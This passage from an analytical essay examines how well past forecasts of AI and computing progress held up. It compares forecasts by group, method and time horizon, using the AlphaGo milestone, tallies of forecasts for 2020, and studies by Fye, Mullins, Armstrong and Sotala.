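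| Forecaster | Year made | Date expected | Compared with the win in March 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times article | 1997 | 2097 or later | About 80 years too late |
| Feng-Hsiung Hsu | 2007 | By 2017 | Correct |
| Hiroshi Yamashita, a Go programmer | 2011 | 2015 | One year too early |
| Turing centenary audience | 2012 | 2022 or later, with one exception | At least six years too late |
| Rémi Coulom, author of the program Crazy Stone | 2014 | About 2024 ("maybe") | Eight years too late |
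| Michael Bowling, who built a near-perfect poker program | 2015 | By 2020 | Correct |

Yamashita simply extended the trend in the strength of Go programs. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, found that they had been gaining about one stone (the unit of handicap between players) a year. By mid-2012 a leading program was within about five stones of the best professionals, so the trend implied that programs would match them in about 2017. Progress then slowed, which made Coulom's guess look sensible in 2014. But individuals, pairs and university groups had written nearly all the programs, so the trend could not be used to predict how much a rich company with a team of 20 would add.

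After AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, Google's *AlphaGo* (2016) said that experts had expected such a win to take at least another ten years. This account was selective and flattered Google, since some experts had expected the win sooner, though Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player* (2016) also said the general view was that it would take at least a decade. Once the Fan Hui result was public, forecasters did fairly well. Just before the Lee Sedol match, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave AlphaGo a 64% chance of winning, for a Brier score of 0.13.

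### Four explanations

**Experts judged AI by its past failures.** In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. Open Philanthropy describes early researchers who thought that working out how people think was a minor problem they would solve within a few years. When David Wood predicted in 2010 that AI would progress, one of the first objections he had to answer was that such forecasts had always disappointed. Thompson's story to the Turing audience had the same message.

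But the record of early AI predictions was less embarrassing than people remembered. AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* looks at a 1972 poll of computer scientists, whose median forecast for human-level AI was fifty years away, or 2022. That was no more optimistic than the polls of 2012. The field's bad reputation could still have made people cautious, even if only a few famous optimists had earned it. Past disappointment also explains why experts neglected neural networks, which had already failed to meet expectations once. On this explanation, the most cited researchers should have been more sceptical of neural networks than the rest, because they were older than the average academic and had seen more failures. But Müller and Bostrom found that the groups they polled did not differ significantly in their views on methods, apart from whole brain emulation.

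Forecasters had charts of transistors and supercomputers, but no standard chart of how much computing went into training an AI system. Training GPT-3 in 2020 took roughly 600,000 times as much computing as training the Toronto network in 2012. Moore's law would have given a 16-fold increase over those eight years. *On AI and Compute*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses OpenAI's estimate that the computing used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.5 months. It cites Ryan Carey's point that computing per dollar was growing 4 to 12 times more slowly, so most of the increase came from companies spending more.

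A 2010 chart of the computing used in training runs would also have misled people, because it had grown at about the pace of Moore's law until then. Spending took off only after the results of 2012 made it look worthwhile. Forecasters would also have needed a chart of how performance improved with more data and computing. Banko and Brill had drawn one for a small language task, and Grace collected several for Go, where doubling a program's computing gave it about a 65% chance of beating the original version. Extending the trend in Go gave nearly the right date. This is the best evidence for the explanation, although it comes from a single game.

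J. Storrs Hall had anticipated the spending in a 2007 book that Wood summarised. He expected the first primitive systems able to learn in a general way to attract a flood of money and researchers, as the Wright brothers' 1908 demonstrations in Paris had done for aviation. Wood himself did not include data in his list of five sources of progress in AI, which were faster computers, linking computers together, better algorithms, more researchers, and building on earlier results.

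**Forecasts named products instead of methods.** This is true of most lists of predictions for 2020 and of the Pew and Elon surveys, which never asked about machine learning. It explains little about the experts, because the AGI-09 organisers and Müller and Bostrom asked about methods and got unimpressive answers. Norvig described a product, a search engine that writes a synthesis, and was only three or four years early. Hsu's forecast for Go suggests that a person can get the date right while being wrong about the method.

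**The details of these advances were unpredictable, but the general direction was easier to see.** Google's researchers designed the transformer for translation, and nobody in 2010 could have known that it would also be good at programming. Several people had seen part of the general direction, though. One AGI-09 participant suggested that a machine might pass a third-grade exam through "advances in natural language processing", without being as intelligent as a child.

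Asterisk credits the 352 experts Katja Grace surveyed in 2016, three years before GPT-2, with predicting the AI revolution. They did forecast well, but they had already seen neural networks win the ImageNet contest four years running. Their success shows that the boom was predictable in 2016, but it is very little evidence that it was predictable in 2010.

The explanations could all be partly true, but they have different implications that researchers could check. If memories of failure caused the caution, people who entered AI before the 1990s should have been more pessimistic about neural networks than newcomers in the same speciality. The individual answers to the old surveys might show whether they were, if the organisers kept them.

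Testing the effect of missing charts is harder, because everyone now knows what happened. Researchers could train a language model only on text from before 2012 and ask it to forecast the next decade, first without the charts of data and computing and then with them. If the charts improved its forecasts a lot, that would support the missing-charts explanation. Otherwise, the result would support the view that the boom was unpredictable. The same model could answer matched questions about products and methods to test the third explanation.

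The supporters of neural networks may simply have been lucky, since every method had believers and one of them had to be right. Checking this would require collecting and grading the promises that supporters of each method made before 2012. The neural-network researchers would probably do well, because they had said that larger networks and more data would improve recognition, and by 2011 they had been right about speech and traffic signs.

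## Which kinds of forecasters erred least?

Neural-network researchers foresaw progress in their own field better than most people did, but that doesn't show which kinds of forecaster to trust in general. The 2020 forecasts allow a rough comparison of four of the five groups, and studies with larger samples allow a better one. In both, accuracy seems to depend less on the forecaster's group than on the subject and the forecasting method.

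### The tally

The tally covers 51 forecasts and goals from the preceding tables. Two are probabilities with Brier scores and six are unscorable, which leaves 43 with a verdict. Nine of these were correct and 13 partly correct, so about half came true at least in part by their deadlines.

| Forecaster group | Correct | Partly correct | Late | Too cautious | Wrong | Unscorable | Correct or partly correct, of scorable |
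|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic researchers | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 of 4 |
| Firms | 3 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 4 | 9 of 18 (50%) |
| Government bodies | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 7 of 13 (54%) |
| Open forecasting communities | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 6 of 8 (75%) |
| All | 9 | 13 | 5 | 3 | 13 | 6 | 22 of 43 (51%) |

Futurists are missing because none of their predictions in the tables was both published and due in the right years. Kurzweil made his best-known predictions in the 1990s, and Martin Ford gave no date. Academics gave the two probabilities, which scored 0.01 each.

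This sample is hand-picked, so the percentages are a poor guide to how well firms or academics in general were forecasting.

Three sources account for 27 of the 51 entries. Pew and Elon's surveys, whose respondents fit no group neatly, supplied all ten entries for open communities. The Bureau of Labor Statistics made 12 of the 13 government entries, and the chip industry's roadmap supplied the other five. The lead of government bodies over firms therefore means little more than that one statistical office did slightly better than a small, mixed group of companies.

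Five of the 43 predictions were goals, and four of those failed. Without the goals, the overall share that came true at least in part rises from 51% to 55%, and the firms' share rises from 50% to 53%. The ranking of the groups stays the same.

### Comparing like with like

A group that forecast only easy things would look good in the first table, so the next one separates claims about quantities (such as a clock speed or a number of jobs), technical capabilities (what a machine can do) and adoption (what the public does with it). Each cell gives the number of claims that were correct or partly correct, out of those that could be scored.

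| Forecaster group | Quantity | Capability | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic researchers | 0 of 1 | 0 of 3 | none |
| Firms | 4 of 9 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 4 |
| Government bodies | 7 of 13 | none | none |
| Open forecasting communities | none | none | 6 of 8 |
| All | 11 of 23 (48%) | 3 of 8 (38%) | 8 of 12 (67%) |

The open communities forecast only adoption, which was the easiest type to predict. They still did better than firms on adoption forecasts, getting six of eight right while firms got two of four, but these samples are small. If the eight successes and four failures were assigned at random, the communities would get at least six successes about 41% of the time.

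Within this type, a prediction's boldness explains its accuracy better than the forecaster's group does. Matt Cutts and Norvig both worked at Google, but Cutts's safe predictions about search did much better than Norvig's ambitious ones.

Government bodies did slightly better than firms at forecasting quantities (54% against 44%), but they forecast different things. The number of cashiers changes slowly, while the number of connected devices can double in a few years. Only one quantity in the tally had forecasts from two groups. The US Energy Department's planners expected an exaflop computer in 2018, and Shane Legg expected one by about 2020. Legg, who was not building a machine or defending a budget, was two years early, and the planners were four years early.

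None of the eight capability claims was fully correct by its deadline. Three were partly correct, three were late and two were wrong. Six of the predicted capabilities had arrived at least in part by December 2026, which suggests that these forecasters were better at predicting what would happen than when. The academics did worst on these claims, but they had picked the hardest targets, such as simulating a human brain.

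### What larger samples show

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested whether nine attributes of a forecast affected its accuracy. Only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect. Forecasts were more accurate when they used quantitative rather than qualitative methods and when they covered shorter horizons. Forecasts in government documents needed more interpretation than others but succeeded about as often.

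New Space Economy's *Bryce Tech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) lists publication type among the nine attributes. Publication type is the closest of the nine to a forecaster group. It had no effect, which is some evidence that the group matters little. The first study checked 310 forecasts. A 2012 follow-up for the US Defense Department collected 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and could check 1,055 of them. It again found that numerical trend forecasts and short-term forecasts were more accurate.

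These studies counted a forecast as a success if the event came before or after the predicted date by no more than 30% of the time between the forecast and that date, so a forecast made in 2010 for 2020 could be three years out and still count. The tally is stricter. Under the 30% rule, Legg's exaflop forecast would change from late to successful, and arguably so would Norvig's forecast of a search engine that writes a synthesis.

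Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, cite success rates from Fye and colleagues of about 38% for forecasts up to ten years ahead and 14% for longer ones. Most of the forecasts for 2020 were made eight to twelve years ahead, so they fall on both sides of the ten-year boundary.

Open Philanthropy paid for another study to find out whether the same held for long-range forecasts outside technology. In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) examined 16 documents with horizons of ten years or more, including a 1964 RAND Corporation survey of experts, the Club of Rome's *Limits to Growth* and several United Nations projections. They contained 769 forecasts about technology, population, the economy, energy and the environment. Mullins could check 435, and dropped 12 extreme misses before comparing methods.

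| Method | Forecasts | Succeeded | Happened at all, early or late | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trends | 78 | 49% | 67% | 3 |
| Qualitative trends | 36 | 42% | 69% | 1 |
| Models | 107 | 38% | 59% | 5 |
| Scenarios and games | 128 | 31% | 50% | 4 |
| Expert opinion | 58 | 17% | 33% | 1 |

The gap between trends and experts is far too large to be chance, but almost all the expert forecasts come from the RAND survey and were about harder things. RAND's experts speculated about things like "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, while UN demographers projected city populations. The best quantitative results come largely from one NASA study, in which 19 of 28 forecasts succeeded. Without it, the success rate for quantitative trends falls below 40%, about the same as for models.

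The second-to-last column also contradicts an earlier finding by Fye and colleagues that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods at predicting when. In the 2018 study, experts were the worst at both.

Mullins found that accuracy did not decline with longer horizons. Success rates were between 33% and 37% whether the forecast looked ten years ahead, 11 to 20, or more than 20. Part of the reason is the 30% rule, which allows a ten-year forecast three years of error and a 30-year forecast nine, but the earlier study used the same rule and found a steep drop. The mix of subjects doesn't explain the difference either, because the technology forecasts in the 2018 study succeeded 37% of the time. The most likely explanation is that Open Philanthropy had picked the documents partly for their analytical rigour. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our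 Predictions?*, also found that longer horizons did not hurt accuracy in Open Philanthropy's predictions about its own grants.

One of Mullins's headline findings, that every method beat an uninformed guess, is weaker than it sounds. Expert opinion scored 17%, below the 21% Mullins calculated for a guess. The 21% assumes that an event was equally likely to fall in any year of a 59-year window, and the 30% rule gives a typical forecast a target about 12 years wide, roughly a fifth of that window. Mullins counted experts as beating the guess because a statistical test could not show that they were truly worse, but that does not show that they were better.

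Muehlhauser, who had commissioned the study, did not find its guessing baseline convincing and thought it was hard to learn much from such studies (*How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, 2019). Old forecasts are often too vague to check and rarely include the forecaster's level of confidence. Forecasters had little reason to be accurate, since even the people who ran the best-known forecasting exercises seem never to have gone back to score them. Nobody assigned methods to questions at random, so a method's score depends on who used it and for what. These objections also apply to the tally, except for the few forecasts in it that carry a probability.

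### Some subjects are easier

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of one hundred technical innovations that they considered very likely by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, reports that judges rated fewer than half of them good and timely. About 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication were right, compared with fewer than half in every other field. Albright attributes this to the falling cost and rising power of computers, which were already visible in 1967.

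Kott and Perconti found a similar split in forecasts that military writers had made in the 1990s for 2020. They took 81 statements from five sources, one of them a novel, and asked ten senior Army scientists to grade the ones in their own fields. The average grade was 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1. Forecasts about gathering and processing information scored 0.87, and those about weapons, armour and vehicles 0.65.

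This is a much better record than the 2020 forecasts have, but the test was much easier. A technology counted as available if any country had qualified a working system, offered it for sale or put it to experimental use. By that standard, Intel's forecast of brain implants would count as correct, because a few dozen people have them. Kott and Perconti also removed the forecasters' caveats and published their grades two years before the deadline. They were the chief scientist and the director of the Army's research laboratory, and they concluded that such forecasts are useful for planning research. They acknowledged a serious gap in that nobody had counted the technologies the forecasters failed to mention.

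Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, but could not explain why. The forecasts for 2020 don't fit this pattern well, since the chip roadmap got only one of its five numbers right and most of the robots arrived later than predicted. Albright's explanation, that computers were easy to forecast while the main trends held, may account for the difference on chips, because the trend in clock speed had already broken by 2009.

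### Specialists against everyone else

The largest comparison of experts and non-experts on AI itself draws on a database of 257 published predictions, going back to 1950, that researchers at the Singularity Institute, a small AI research group, compiled. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, found that 95 of these gave a date for human-level AI, 62 from experts and 33 from journalists, writers and other amateurs. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint when the author gave a range.

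Experts' and non-experts' dates looked almost identical. Among experts, 34% expected human-level AI in 16 to 25 years, compared with 39% of non-experts. Fifteen older predictions that had already failed had a similar spread. Experts also disagreed widely with each other, often by fifty years. The predictions did not support the popular theory that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death, since only 12 of 55 fell within five years of the end of the predictor's expected lifespan.

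Armstrong and Sotala expected a result like this. Psychologists have found that experts do well at tasks they repeat often with quick, clear feedback, as weather forecasters do. Nobody who predicts human-level AI gets any feedback for decades. They acknowledge that their evidence shows only that experts and amateurs gave similar dates, since most of those dates were still in the future. The database may also be skewed. Muehlhauser thought a search by people from other circles, such as machine-learning researchers, might have found quite different forecasts.

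In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting, ran a tournament on long-term risks with 80 specialists and 89 "superforecasters", generalists who had done exceptionally well in earlier contests about world events. In 2025 it compared the forecasts whose dates had passed with what had actually happened. Across all subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate.

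Both the specialists and the superforecasters were too cautious about AI, the superforecasters more so. The specialists gave an 8.6% chance that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the superforecasters gave 2.3%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, so the two forecasts have Brier scores of 0.84 and 0.95, close to the worst possible score of 1. The specialists also gave at least twice as much probability as the superforecasters to the scores that AI models reached on three standard tests. Knowing the field helped a little when AI was improving faster than it had in the past.

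### Two verdicts on futurists

Two reviews from 2022 disagree about futurists. One, by Luu, scored the accuracy of each of several well-known futurists and gave the physicist Michio Kaku 3%, below Kurzweil's 7%. Luu thought Kaku relied on "panacea thinking", which treats a few technologies, such as quantum physics and biotechnology, as the answer to almost everything. John Naisbitt, who looked for trends in newspapers, made predictions that were too vague to score, but Luu thought he had probably got the big picture better than anyone else on the list except Patrick Dixon.

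On his blog, Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky, then running Open Philanthropy, reviewed predictions that the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein had made 30 to 50 years ahead or more. Asimov and Clarke got about half right and Heinlein about 35%, and Karnofsky called the record "fine". He was most impressed by Asimov, whose correct predictions were the least obvious.

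The two reviews cover mostly different people, so their numbers don't really conflict, and the disagreement is over what the numbers mean. Getting half of one's predictions right is impressive if each one looked unlikely at the time, but it is a poor record for a reader about to spend money based on them. Deciding between these views would require a baseline, such as the score of an ordinary educated person who answered the same questions in the same year. Muehlhauser found that nearly every study lacked one.

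Karnofsky also asked whether forecasts can guide the kind of decisions about the distant future that Open Philanthropy makes. He argued that present-day forecasts about AI should be more accurate than the writers' forecasts because far more work goes into them. *Dan Luu futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that Luu disagrees and counts the futurists' record as evidence against such long-range efforts. More work should help with forecasts that rest on evidence, but the AGI-09 participants had also thought hard about AI, and that did not lead them to neural networks.

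### Trend lines against judgement

Evidence beyond the studies by Fye and Mullins also favours extrapolating trends. Hiroshi Yamashita's trend line for Go was one year out, while the forecast of an audience full of eminent computer scientists was at least six years too late. Extending the trend in supercomputer speed gave a better date for the exaflop machine than the Energy Department's planners did. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, also conclude that models beat expert judgement.

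Extending the trend was clearly best for only one of the five computing quantities, supercomputers. Judgement did best on chips, where engineers knew the physical reasons the trends were ending.

Extrapolating from trends also can't predict something that has no history. The US National Academies warned in a report on disruptive technology that relying only on historical data overemphasises gradual improvement and leaves people open to surprise. The growth after 2012 in the computing used to train AI is an example.

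Armstrong and Sotala suggest judging whether a trend deserves trust by asking whether it would still have held if history had gone slightly differently. Moore's law passes this test, since it seems to need only a market economy and no catastrophe. Robin Hanson's model, which predicts the next economic revolution from the dates of the farming and industrial revolutions, fails because a different climate or less coal could easily have moved those dates. The test is useful but incomplete. The trend in clock speed would also have passed, but it ended when chips got too hot.

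Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish "grind", progress from steady work and money, from insight. People can forecast grind fairly well, but nobody knows when an insight will come. In 2012 this looked like a good reason to distrust anyone who predicted AI from computer speed. Armstrong and Sotala thought that simulating a whole brain was one of the few routes to AI that clearly needed only grind. But Henry Markram promised to do it and failed, while large language models improved mostly through grind. Forecasters needed to know whether AI depended on grind or insight, and most of them guessed wrong.

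### Do sellers overstate?

Many forecasters with something to sell expected too much too soon, including Ericsson, Cisco and General Motors, but so did almost everyone else. Excluding the Bureau of Labor Statistics' job forecasts, 25 forecasts and goals in the tally missed wholly or in part, and in 22 of them the forecaster expected too much too soon. Those 22 include all five misses by Pew and Elon's respondents, who had nothing in particular to sell, and all four by academics. The three forecasts that were too low all came from firms, and were the roadmap's transistor count and IDC's two estimates of the world's data, which a maker of data storage had paid for.

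Academics also have an interest in selling their ideas, since they need funding. A forecaster's interest is a reason to check a claim, but it is a poor guide to the direction of the error, at least in this sample.

In the larger studies, Fye and colleagues and Mullins both found that forecasts put events too late as often as too early, which seems to contradict the view that forecasters expect too much too soon. However, a forecast can only have an error in years if the event happened, as it had for 236 of the 423 forecasts in the 2018 study. The comparison therefore leaves out forecasts of events that never happened, which are the most over-optimistic. The hand-picked sample has the opposite bias, since bold claims are easier to find than cautious ones. The true balance is probably between what the two kinds of sample show.

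### Do sceptics do better?

The tally can't show which kinds of forecasters erred least, because it leaves out forecasts that little would change. Among the forecasts it omits, sceptics did well on several questions. DARPA's panel was right that existing trends would not deliver an exaflop computer by 2015, and those who expected little from the semantic web were also right.

The most famous success for a sceptic dates from 1965, when the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in a RAND report that the AI methods of the day would not lead to general intelligence. Armstrong and colleagues compare his report with the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop. Dreyfus was right and the workshop's organisers were badly wrong, even though they were leading scientists writing about their own field and he was an outsider. Muehlhauser expected to side with Dreyfus's critics, but after reading the report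 he found it largely correct, for roughly the right reasons.

Other sceptics were right by accident. In 1961 the librarian Mortimer Taube dismissed AI by relying on a theorem about the limits of formal logic, without explaining why human brains escape those limits. He also seemed to argue that machine learning was impossible while admitting that programs had learned to play games. Anyone who scored only the outcome in 1980 would have rated Taube as highly as Dreyfus.

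Sceptical predictions about AI also held up badly after 2020. Hanson's estimate that human-level AI was at least a century away looks much less plausible in 2026 than it did in 2019. Jonathan Grudin did not expect the semantic web to achieve its aims even by 2030, but chatbots now do much of what it was meant to do. In 2022, superforecasters were more sceptical about AI than specialists were, and their forecasts were less accurate. Someone who always bet against AI would have won nearly every year from 1956 to about 2012, but would have lost often since then.

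Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, took a more useful position in 1961. He thought the computers of the time were poorly suited to recognising patterns or translating languages, and suggested that these jobs might need a different kind of machine, in which no single component has a simple, easily described function. This is a fair description of a neural network. Two years later he also correctly expected nothing spectacular from simulated nerve cells for a decade or two, barring a breakthrough in the study of the brain.
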